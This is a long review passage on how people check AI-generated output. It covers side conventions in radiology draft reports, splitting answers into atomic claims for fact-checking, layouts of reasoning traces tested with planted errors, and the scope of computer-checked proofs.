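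Naming a nearby object made no reliable difference even to scanning. Readers first had to find that object, such as a shelf, and some of the named objects were too large to narrow the search much. "On the desk" may therefore be much less useful than "in the lower right of the image" when the desk fills half the picture.

The instructions were always correct, so the experiments don't show what happens when a location is wrong. A reader who is told to look in the upper left and finds nothing there may search the rest of the picture or conclude that the object is missing.

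### Left and right on a chest X-ray

Doctors normally view a frontal chest X-ray as if the patient were facing them, so the patient's left is on the viewer's right. Suppose an AI system writes "There is a nodule in the left lung" in a draft report, and the nodule appears on the right side of the screen. The claim is true because medical reports use the patient's left and right, but a reader who uses the screen's left and right will reject it.

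| Draft report | Actual location | Reader uses the patient's sides | Reader uses the screen's sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nodule in the left lung" | Left lung, right side of screen | Accepts a true claim | Rejects a true claim (false alarm) |
| "Nodule in the right lung" | Left lung, right side of screen | Rejects a false claim (hit) | Accepts a false claim |

The second row is especially worrying because the model and the reader could make the same mistake. If the model reported the nodule's side of the screen as the patient's side, a reader who did the same would find the report matched the image.

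Patients who don't know the convention would get every such claim backwards. If a trained reader uses the wrong frame for only 10% of claims about sides and makes no other mistakes, the hit rate would be 90% and the false alarm rate 10%, giving a sensitivity (d') of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. If the reader slips on 20% of claims, d' falls to 1.68. The criterion stays at zero in both cases because the slips affect true and false claims equally, so telling the reader to be more suspicious would not fix the problem.

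Vertical position is easier. If the patient was standing, "upper" means the same direction relative to the patient, the screen and gravity. If the patient was lying down, the head is no longer above the feet, and Carlson's results suggest that a reader might misunderstand "above". But familiar phrases about the body can keep their meaning whatever the patient's posture. A bruise "above the knee" is on the thigh even when the patient is in bed.

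A box or arrow on the image shows the location without relying on the words "left" and "right". Results from Sholl and Egeth and from Rehrig and colleagues suggest that this should save search time and avoid some confusion about sides. But neither group tested AI output, and none of the experiments described here compared draft reports with and without boxes, so the size of any benefit for radiology is unknown.

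A box could also hide an error in the text. If the draft says "right lung" but the box surrounds a nodule in the left lung, the reader may see the nodule and accept the whole sentence without checking which lung it is in. This matters because a surgeon or another doctor may later read the report without the image. A box also can't support a claim such as "no nodules in either lung", because the reader still has to search both lungs to verify it.

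It may be safer to give the location in both frames and add the box, as in "nodule in the patient's left lung (right side of the image)". A reader who knows the X-ray has the standard orientation can then spot an error like "left lung (left side of the image)" before looking for the nodule. The two descriptions will still agree if the model gets both wrong, so the reader also needs to compare the claim with the image. X-rays usually carry an "L" or "R" that marks the patient's side, and showing this letter next to an enlarged view of the box would let the reader check the side and the nodule together.

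## Splitting an answer into separate claims

Suppose someone asks a model in June 2026 whether new buses have made a bus line more punctual, and the model answers:

"Line 7 got excellent new buses in March 2025, and delays fell by a third because the doors are wider. It is now more punctual than Line 4 on weekdays."

If part of an answer is wrong, readers can't tell which part from a verdict of "false" on the whole answer. A common remedy is to split the answer into atomic claims, each a single proposition that a reader can check separately. Most automatic fact-checking programs start this way, and some experimental interfaces now show people the split claims too.

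### From two sentences to five claims

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split answers into claims in five steps. The model first separated the propositions in each sentence, then replaced pronouns and incomplete names. Third, it restored missing times, causes and comparisons, and fourth, it added any other context the claim depended on. Finally, it revised each claim so that someone could check it objectively. Similar steps turn the bus answer into five claims.

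| Words in the answer | Claim to check | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Line 7 got excellent new buses in March 2025 | Line 7 got new buses in March 2025 | "Excellent" is an opinion, so it goes |
| delays fell by a third | Delays on Line 7 fell by a third after March 2025 | The line and the date come back |
| the doors are wider | The new buses on Line 7 have wider doors than the old ones | The claim now names both things it compares |
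| because | The wider doors caused the fall in delays on Line 7 | The causal link becomes a claim of its own |
| It is now more punctual than Line 4 on weekdays | In June 2026, Line 7 was more punctual than Line 4 on weekdays | "It" and "now" go, and the condition stays |

Each of these changes involves some interpretation, which the model doing the splitting can get wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a more cautious splitter called Claimify. It first removes uncheckable content, then looks for ambiguity, and splits a sentence only if readers would probably agree on what it means. For example, "AI has advanced solar power and farming at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company or only one at each. When the question and the surrounding text don't settle this, Claimify drops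 the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear.

Claimify also puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "[In June 2026,] Line 7 was more punctual than Line 4 on weekdays". The brackets show the reader which words were not in the original sentence. But a reader who sees only the finished list can't tell that Claimify dropped a sentence, so the original answer should stay visible.

### Scoring an answer by its claims

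Splitting became a standard way to measure accuracy after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed a simple score:

factual precision = claims the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Suppose the transport authority's records confirm four of the five claims in the bus answer. They don't confirm the causal claim, because the authority also removed several stops in March 2025. The answer then scores 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

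Min and colleagues had people check the facts in biographies written by three 2023 AI systems against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies and 71.5% of those in biographies by Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, which makes whole sentences awkward to judge.

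FActScore rests on three assumptions: there is no dispute about whether the source supports each claim, the source doesn't contradict itself, and every claim matters equally. It also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built on openly available models, restates these assumptions.

Niwa and colleagues dropped the assumption that every claim matters equally. They collected 170 answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, containing 1,913 claims, about 11 per answer. Annotators judged that only 25% of the claims answered the question directly, while 65% gave supplementary information and 9% were irrelevant. Among the claims that the evidence could settle, about 22% were wrong in both the direct and supplementary groups. But all six language models tested as checkers were less accurate on the direct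 answers. In the bus example, the person asked whether the new buses had made the line more punctual. Only the causal claim credits the buses, so the answer scores 80% even though it gets the main point wrong.

The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since a claim about a ban in California could also yield the claim "California exists". Adding "Line 7 exists" and "Line 4 exists" to the bus claims would raise the score from 80% to 86% without changing the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitting methods on 396 chatbot answers and got from about 7,400 to 27,700 claims, depending on the method.

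"Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims" ignores the size of claims and tests whether they follow from the text, cover its checkable details, and keep the context that affects the verdict. Claimify and another method, VeriScore, did equally well on the first test, with 99% of their claims following from the text. But Claimify's claims covered 88% of the checkable details and VeriScore's only 56%, so someone who read VeriScore's list instead of the answer would miss nearly half of what needed checking. GPT-4o made most of these judgments, and people reviewed samples of them.

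People also disagree about where to split. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) split 13 German administrative documents by hand, with two people working independently on three of them, and had seven language models split 800. Despite detailed guidelines that the researchers had revised several times, people and models differed in how finely they split and in whether they repeated a condition in every claim it applied to. The researchers illustrate this by asking how many facts are in "The dog was brown and very tall".

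Schmidt and colleagues proposed a visual tool to help annotators resolve such differences. It would show several annotators' claims beside the original text, with diagrams of who or what each claim refers to, so that the annotators could see why they disagreed and rewrite the guidelines. They did not test the design with users, so it is unknown whether the tool would make annotators agree more or work faster.

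### Small claims and claims that stand alone

A claim can be too short to identify who it is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson and says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the separate claim is only "Ann Jansson won a medal", a document about someone else with the same name could support it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" to the claim prevents this mistake.

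Too much context makes a claim harder to verify. If the claim also gives Jansson's date of birth and club, the reader has to confirm those too, and few documents about the medal will mention them. Gunjal and Durrett call a claim a "molecular fact" if it identifies its subject unambiguously and adds as little as possible. When several wordings do this, they prefer the one that the most documents could support.

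They tested the idea with an automatic checker and 726 claims from biographies of people who shared their names with others. The checker's accuracy was 68.7% with atomic claims, which averaged about eight words, and 74.7% with molecular ones, which averaged 15. An answer counted as correct only if the checker gave the right verdict and, for a supported claim, matched it only to evidence about the right person.

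In the published breakdown of errors, the checker caught 22% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 2% of the supported ones when the claims were atomic. With molecular claims, it caught 39% and wrongly rejected about 6%. Sensitivity (d') works out to about 1.3 in both cases, so the extra context made the checker stricter but no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Accuracy rose because the checker matched fewer claims to evidence about the wrong person, which still matters to anyone who wants to read the evidence as well as the verdict.

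Extra context can also make it harder to find which part of a claim is wrong. Gunjal and Durrett describe the claim "The album was released in 2018", which one method expanded to say that the album was a compilation. If the source confirms the date but doesn't mention a compilation, a checker will reject the whole claim, and the reader may think the date is wrong. This kind of problem affected 1.7% to 9.6% of claims, depending on the method.

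It is hard to tell in advance how much context a claim needs. In an example by Metropolitansky and Larson, "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but it comes from a podcast about electric vehicles, and Smith may oppose regulation of other industries. They suggest checking the claim twice, once as it stands and once with all the available context. If the verdict changes, the claim as it stands left out something important.

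### What a list of claims loses

If the splitter drops the word "because", the causal claim is lost. The bus answer then becomes four true claims and scores 100%. A reader may confirm that the doors are wider and that delays fell without asking whether the wider doors reduced the delays. Listing the causal claim separately helps, but that claim is usually the hardest to check, because a timetable can show that delays fell but not why.

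Comparisons need to stay whole for a similar reason. "Line 7 is more punctual than Line 4" could be true even if both lines had got worse and Line 4 had got worse faster. Splitting it into "Line 7 is punctual" and "Line 4 is less punctual" would add a claim the model never made.

A list also loses the emphasis of the original answer. The width of the doors was a passing detail there, but in the list it takes up as much space as the fall in delays. The list doesn't show what the answer omitted, either. If Line 7 now runs half as often as before, all five claims could be true and a passenger would still be misled. Someone who checks the claims one at a time has no reason to look up how often the buses run.

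### Ten claims at 95%

Long answers are likely to contain an error even when each claim is very likely to be true. If ten claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, about four in ten such answers will contain at least one error. With 20 claims, the chance that all are true falls to 36%. For a ten-claim answer to have a 95% chance of being entirely true, each claim would need to be about 99.5% likely to be true.

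Errors are rarely independent. If the model has confused Line 7 with Line 17, several claims will probably be wrong together. For the same overall error rate, this clustering leaves more answers with no errors. If an answer has ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true could be as high as 95% if errors always came ten at a time, or as low as 50% if no answer had more than one.

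Splitting an answer into separate claims gives readers more chances to catch errors, but also to reject true claims by mistake. If a reader wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, they will reject at least one claim in about 40% of ten-claim answers that are entirely correct, so readers need a way to recheck the claims they reject.

### Do automatic checkers do better with smaller claims?

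*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of finding doubtful statements by asking a model the same question several times and checking which statements recur. Scoring separate claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

The best size for a claim depends on the checker and is not always the smallest. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) tested claims containing one to 16 facts and found that confidence peaked at different sizes for different checkers. One checker did best with two facts per claim. The researchers then trained a program to stop splitting at the size that suited the checker, which raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing methods.

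*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a splitter trained with feedback from a checker. The splitter did better than the methods it was compared with, but balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) was only 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The checker was small, with seven billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

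These results are weak evidence about human readers. The claim size that works best for a program depends on how its developers trained it, and programs can react to context in ways that people probably would not. When Niwa and colleagues gave the checkers the original question and the full answer along with each claim, the scores of all four open models fell, though a person would probably want to see both.

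### Do people?

None of the experiments described here timed people checking the same text both whole and split into claims. The closest comparison is *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which studied how people judge whether a summary is faithful to a long document. For 120 summaries of stories and medical papers, some annotators rated each summary as a whole and others judged it clause by clause. The researchers converted both kinds of judgment to a 100-point scale.

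Scores for the same summary varied less between annotators when they judged clauses, with an average standard deviation of 7.8 points instead of 14.0. Part of this difference may arise because random errors on single clauses tend to cancel out in an average. Closer agreement also doesn't show that the scores were more accurate, since annotators can agree on a wrong verdict. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

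In a further test, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in some clauses of story summaries and timed the annotators. Without help finding the evidence, annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly. Their median time per clause was 116 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary and 41 seconds over all clauses. Krishna and colleagues attribute the speedup to growing familiarity with the story. Nearly all the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source before judging any of the summary. But Krishna and colleagues didn't time judgments of whole summaries, so we can't tell from this test whether splitting saved time.

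In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) timed people checking claims, but combined splitting with other help. They broke each claim into about three questions, such as "Who invented social security?", and gave people the answers. Compared with people who had only a search bar, paid crowdworkers given this help were 10% more accurate and slightly faster, while volunteers given it were 4% more accurate and about 20% faster.

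Most of this benefit could have come from the answers, which saved people from searching. Fan and colleagues also gave people a relevant Wikipedia passage, or background on the people and things in the claim, without questions. The questions and answers helped more, which suggests that breaking up the claim was useful in itself, though the answers may just have been better evidence because they came from the wider web.

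### Researchers with a list of claims

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at NASA, is the most direct test of split claims with working professionals. Its interface splits both a model's answer and the papers behind it into claims, then matches the two sets. When a reader clicks a claim in the answer, the interface shows the matching claim and its evidence. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer included, and red cards show relevant claims that it omitted, which an ordinary list of claims does not show.

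The 26 participants worked in research roles in fields such as chemistry, physics and aerospace. Each edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words on four papers about Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary citation interface for the other, where clicking a highlighted sentence showed the source text. PaperTrail therefore differed from the ordinary interface in two ways, because it matched claims rather than sentences to the sources and also gave information about omissions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues varied which interface came first and suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft.

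| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Similarity of edited text to the model's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Workload rating | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |
| Clicks on source information | 8.3 | 12.5 | No |

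PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the model, but they kept about as much of its text as with ordinary citations. Participants who trusted the model more tended to edit less when they had ordinary citations (a correlation of 0.57), but trust and editing were almost unrelated when they used PaperTrail (0.06).

Lack of time is a plausible explanation. More than half of the participants mentioned it, and one wrote that the time limit had made them depend more on the AI and check less. The system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, though it answered a set of suggested questions immediately. Some participants also found the screen cluttered. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, including some who said the slow responses had kept them from engaging with the material.

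The experiment doesn't show whether people caught more errors with PaperTrail. Nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts, and the similarity measure weights every changed word equally. Correcting one wrong number in a 300-word draft would lower the score by less than 0.01, while rewriting a correct paragraph could lower it a lot. A participant who used PaperTrail to find and fix the only serious error would score almost the same as one who changed nothing.

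Lower trust is equally hard to interpret. Participants may have noticed real errors, or a screen full of red cards may have made them more suspicious of everything. PaperTrail's own mistakes may also have lowered trust. In tests on two existing sets of scientific claims, its splitter recovered 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also note that users couldn't easily tell whether a claim was unsupported because the model had made an error or because the material PaperTrail had extracted was incomplete.

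### Are smaller claims easier to check?

The argument for splitting an answer is that a short claim gives the reader less to remember and a clearer choice between true and false. The steadier scores in the clause-by-clause experiment fit this argument. Judging each claim separately also shows where the reader thinks the error is.

But a short claim can require a long search. The annotators who judged story summaries needed to know the whole story, and they got faster because what they learned while checking one clause helped with the next. An interface that shuffles claims or gives each one to a different person would lose this advantage. Suppose a person needs five minutes to read the transport authority's report and 20 seconds to compare each claim with it. One person can check ten claims in a little over eight minutes. Ten people who check one claim each will finish about three minutes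 sooner but spend 53 minutes in total, and none of them will see enough of the answer to notice what it left out.

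## Laying out a model's reasoning as lists, plans or graphs

To check a calculation, a reader has to follow how each step depends on earlier ones, so splitting the answer into atomic claims isn't enough. Many models now show their intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before or beside the answer. A designer can present the trace as paragraphs, a numbered list, a plan or a diagram.

Two experiments compared ways of laying out a model's reasoning by planting errors in it and asking people to find the faulty step. People did worst with plain step-by-step text in one experiment and best with it in the other.

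### The same solution as text, code or a graph

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used grade-school maths problems. In one, the task is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The sides are 60 and 120 inches, or 5 and 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Suppose a solution wrongly converts 60 inches to 6 feet and gets 60 square feet. The table shows roughly how that step would look in each of the four formats.

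| Format | The faulty step |
|---|---|
| Plain text | A sentence in a written solution: "The width is 60 ÷ 12 = 6 feet" |
| Interactive text | The same sentence on its own, with key numbers in the same colours as in the problem |
| Interactive code | A line that divides 60 by 12, beside a panel that lists the width as 6 |
| Interactive graph | An arrow marked "÷ 12" from a box with "60 inches" to a box with "6 feet" |

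All three interactive formats also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers in a panel on the left, gave each variable its own colour, and had buttons for moving back and forth through the steps.

Zhou and colleagues took 450 faulty solutions from an existing dataset, 50 for each of nine kinds of error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit, and added 50 correct solutions. Each solution had four to seven steps. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tagged the facts, steps and calculations in each solution. The researchers used the tags to produce all four formats, so the reasoning was the same in each.

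The participants were 129 undergraduates at two American universities, who worked in a classroom with no time limit. Zhou and colleagues excluded four whose average times were very short or very long. Each student saw only one format and judged ten solutions, nine of them wrong. Students who rejected a solution had to say which step was wrong.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
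|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Participants gave more accurate verdicts and found the faulty step more often with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The differences in time were not reliable when Zhou and colleagues compared the formats in pairs. Their paper also prints the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, faulty steps and time. At least two of these are almost certainly copying mistakes, so the pairwise comparisons are the better guide.

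The students' verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Each student saw one correct solution, which gives about 31 verdicts on correct solutions per format, too few to compare how often students wrongly rejected them.

The results for locating errors are more convincing, because a random guess among four to seven steps would be right only 14 to 25% of the time. Students with plain text did far better than that, and those with the graph did better still.

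Drawing the reasoning as a graph may explain only part of that format's 19-point gain in localization over plain text. Interactive text, which draws no connections between steps, gained 13 points. Verdicts did not differ reliably among the three interactive formats. Most of the improvement may come from some combination of the side panel, colours, summary and buttons, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

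### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve each problem with six different prompts. The problems were arithmetic, logic puzzles and "multi-hop" questions, which require facts from more than one passage. Applied to the bathroom problem, the six formats would look roughly like this:

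| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The answer, from a prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning |
| Simple chain | The calculation, step by step |
| Several chains | Separate attempts at the problem, with a score for how well they agree |
| Plan | "Convert both sides to feet, then multiply", followed by the calculation |
| Subproblems | "How wide is the room in feet?" and its answer, then the next question |
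| Template | A general method for area problems, then its use on this room |

Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted one error in each of 42 traces, covering nine problems. Each error was either a miscalculation or a false premise, and the researchers checked by hand that the trace contained no other errors.

The participants were 50 students recruited in class, and each worked on one type of problem. In the error-finding task, each student judged all six versions of a single problem in random order. Some versions contained an error. Students could pick the step they thought was wrong, "No error" or "I cannot determine".

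| Format | Errors caught (hits) | False alarms | Faulty step found, out of all errors | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 15 of 26 (58%) | 3 |
| Simple chain | 22 of 24 (92%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 11 |
| Several chains | 43 of 46 (93%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 30 of 46 (65%) | 0 |
| Plan | 23 of 24 (96%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 13 |
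| Subproblems | 24 of 26 (92%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 7 |

(Five people saw no difference between the formats. "Several chains" has more judgements because people judged each chain separately.)

Lim and colleagues recorded how long people took but don't report the times. They report localization only for readers who picked a step, at 95.5% for the simple chain, 90.5% for subproblems and 57.1% for plans. The table counts every trace with an error, including those where readers missed the error or couldn't say where it was.

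They conclude that simple chains better support both detecting and locating errors, but their counts support the claim about locating better than the claim about detecting. People caught 92 to 96% of the errors in every format, and the chain's 92% was the lowest rate. The chain did bring the fewest false alarms, with 2 out of 26 against 5 out of 24 for subproblems, but chance could easily explain that gap (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.24). Sensitivity (d') is about 2.9 for the direct answer, 2.8 for the chain, 2.6 for plans and 2.2 for subproblems, but with so few judgements each value could be off by about 1.

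The measure also counts "I cannot determine" as a report of an error. On the traces that contained an error, nobody chose this option for the direct answer or the simple chain, but people chose it 8 times out of 77 for plans, subproblems and templates. Some of the false alarms in these formats may therefore have come from readers who were confused rather than readers who thought they had found a mistake.

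For localization, the difference between chains and plans is large enough to take seriously (21 of 24 against 12 of 24, p ≈ 0.01), but the difference between chains and subproblems is not (p ≈ 0.29). These p-values are approximate because the tests treat every judgement as independent, although each person contributed several.

A plan may make it unclear where an error is. If the plan lists multiplication where it should list division, the mistake appears in both the plan and the calculation, and a reader could reasonably point to either. All 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan described the type of error incorrectly, which also suggests confusion. With the simple chain, 10 of 21 described it correctly.

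In a separate task, Lim and colleagues asked people to pick the step that mattered most for the answer, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was weak for the simple chain (0.30) and weaker for plans (0.26), subproblems (0.19) and templates (0.11). Headings and subquestions helped some readers notice where the reasoning changed direction, but didn't help them agree on which step to check most carefully.

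### Why the two experiments differ

People found 66% of the faulty steps in Zhou and colleagues' plain text and 88% in Lim and colleagues' simple chains, though both formats were ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Something other than the choice between text and structure must have made the second task easier.

Participants in the second experiment caught nearly every error in every format, likely in part because each of them saw six versions of the same problem. After one or two versions they probably knew the answer, so if a planted error changed the final result, they could notice it by comparing versions.

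The traces in the second experiment were also shorter, averaging just under four steps. Its interface listed the steps and let readers choose the faulty one from a menu, while the first experiment showed plain text as a series of paragraphs and had readers type the faulty step into a box. The simple chain in the second experiment may therefore have had some of the advantages of the interactive text. If so, the best format in one experiment and the worst in the other differed more than their shared name, "chain of thought", suggests.

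Zhou and colleagues displayed one solution in four ways, whereas Lim and colleagues had the model write six solutions, which, as they acknowledge, could differ in length, wording and detail as well as structure. A plan or a template adds text that the reader has to understand and compare with the calculation, while a graph of an existing solution adds no reasoning and shows directly where each number came from.

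#### Did the buttons help?

Interactivity is an obvious explanation for the difference, since none of the formats in the second experiment were interactive. Revealing steps one at a time seems not to have been essential, because students found about 80% of the faulty steps both with the interactive text, which did this, and with the interactive code, which showed all its lines at once. Only 57% of the students who used the code format were neutral or positive about its step-by-step controls, compared with 97% for the graph.

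Zhou and colleagues logged every click but don't report whether students who clicked more found more errors. A static graph with the same panel and colours would be a better test of whether clicking helps. If people did as well with it, designers could put the same layout in a printed report.

#### Different problems, similar people

The first experiment used only arithmetic, which suits a graph because each number comes from earlier numbers by a definite operation. In one multi-hop example from the second experiment, the question is which of two magazines started first. The reader has to check two dates against two passages, and an arrow from the dates to the answer wouldn't show whether the passages support those dates. Lim and colleagues don't give separate results for each type of problem, so we can't tell whether plans did badly on arithmetic too.

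Differences between the participants are a less likely explanation. Both groups were students who volunteered after announcements in class, and those in the first experiment had all taken a maths course beyond high school. Neither experiment shows how well a graph would work for someone who struggles with the maths, or for an accountant who checks calculations every day.

However, participants could expect more errors in the first experiment, where 90% of the solutions were wrong. Students who noticed this had reason to keep looking until they found a mistake. In the second experiment, about half the traces were wrong (leaving aside the several-chains format), so giving up and answering "No error" was more reasonable.

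#### Errors in only two formats

Lim and colleagues planted errors in the multi-hop questions only in the subproblem and template formats, because errors were hard to insert cleanly in the others. The multi-hop questions came with about 156 words to read on average, compared with 40 for the arithmetic problems, so only readers of subproblems and templates had errors to find in long texts.

This also affects the false alarms. If the 50 people were split evenly among the three types of problem, about 17 of the 26 correct simple chains were answers to multi-hop questions, compared with about 8 of 24 for subproblems. If people raise false alarms at different rates on arithmetic and multi-hop questions, the two formats' rates would differ even if the format had no effect.

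But the uneven placement of errors across question types can't explain why people located fewer errors with plans than with simple chains, since neither format had errors in the multi-hop questions. It might explain part of the poor result for templates, but probably not all of it, because people located 73% of the errors in subproblems, which had the same disadvantage.

The two experiments are compatible if layout helps when it makes the source of each value easier to see, and hurts when it adds another description of the reasoning to check. This is a hypothesis, because nobody has yet compared a graph, a plan and a numbered chain using the same people and the same errors. The evidence that interactive formats work better than plain text is stronger, because it comes from 125 people who judged ten solutions each, while the evidence that plans hurt comes from 48 judgements.

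### Showing the reasoning at once, later or on request

A designer can also hide the reasoning until the reader asks for it. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested this with 68 people recruited online, split into three groups of 22 or 23. The first group saw the reasoning together with the answer, the second saw it after a short delay, and the third had a button to show or hide it.

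Each participant saw answers to six short factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Three came with correct reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. In the paper's Miami example, the answer is correctly "no" in both versions, but the flawed reasoning starts by placing Miami in California. Participants then accepted or rejected each answer and rated their trust and confidence.

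| Reasoning appears | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer | 89% | 3.92 | 5.66 |
| After a delay | 95% | 3.91 | 5.60 |
| On request | 88% | 4.03 | 5.59 |

None of these differences were significant. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and most people can answer the Miami question without reading any reasoning. Sun and colleagues don't report how often people with the button used it.

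People accepted 94% of the answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. If every answer was correct even when its reasoning was flawed, as in the Miami example, the flaws mainly led people to reject more correct answers. Someone who notices a flaw in the reasoning still has to check whether the conclusion is true.

Sun and colleagues didn't ask people to point to the faulty step, so their results don't show whether a delay or a button makes errors harder to find. In written comments, participants asked for separate steps so they could see where the reasoning went wrong. Some wanted a summary first, with the full version available if needed.

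### What people like and what helps them

Participants' preferences are easy to collect, and companies may use them to choose a layout. In the first experiment, these preferences would have been a fairly good guide. Students rated the graph highest for understanding the solution and identifying errors, and they did best with it. But they rated the code format highest for engagement, and they most wanted to study maths with the interactive text, which had the lowest scores of the three interactive formats.

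In the second experiment, plans were narrowly voted the most helpful format overall, with 13 votes against 11 each for the simple chain and subproblems. Plans also showed the clearest contrast between preference and performance, since people using them failed to locate half of the errors. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, the simple chain came first with 16 votes and plans got six. So people may have had a reasonable idea of which format exposed errors, but chose their overall favourite for other reasons.

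People also gave the simple chain the highest rating for how far they would rely on the reasoning, 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for plans. Lim and colleagues count this in the chain's favour. But people gave these ratings on a problem without planted errors, so the ratings can't show whether readers would rely less on a simple chain when it was wrong.

Showing a model's reasoning can also raise trust without helping people judge the answer. *Explaining Too Much?* compared reasoning summaries and full reasoning traces with the answer alone. Summaries made people trust the model more but left their performance unchanged. Full traces from one wordy model made people perform worse than they did with the answer alone. In every condition, people overestimated how well they had done.

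*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who could not verify the solution they were shown. Reasoning traces, and explanations written after the answer, made them more likely to accept both right and wrong solutions, without making them better at telling the two apart. The students in the maths experiments, however, could check the reasoning by recalculating each step. If readers can't check the steps, a neat graph could easily mislead them as much as a neat paragraph.

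### When a computer checks the steps

In mathematics and software, a person can sometimes skip checking the model's reasoning. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The reader still has to check that the formal statement at the top matches what people think has been proved.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first proof, by Andrew Wiles, was 129 pages long, and experts took months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in the language of the proof assistant Lean. Claude took 11 days, and the proof has 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading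 it at one line per second would take 150 days without a break, but the statement it proves fits on one line.

A mistake in that line could make the whole proof worthless. Suppose the formal statement accidentally covered only odd values of a, b and c. It would be trivially true, because aⁿ + bⁿ would always be even and cⁿ always odd. The proof assistant would accept a short proof, and a reader who saw only "Fermat's Last Theorem: verified" would be misled. Leaving out the word "positive" would be less dangerous, because the statement would then be false (0³ + 1³ = 1³) and the proof assistant should reject any attempted proof.

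Statements about software are usually harder to summarise. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A reader might conclude that the libraries now have no bugs.

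The proofs cover only 239 test programs that pass data to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that its program exits normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. It assumes a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and of the Linux operating system.

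This is still much stronger than ordinary testing, which tries only some of the possible inputs. But it doesn't show that the output is correct, because an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy the same property. To evaluate the claim, a reader needs to know which programs, inputs and failures it covers, and whether the models of the processor and Linux are accurate.

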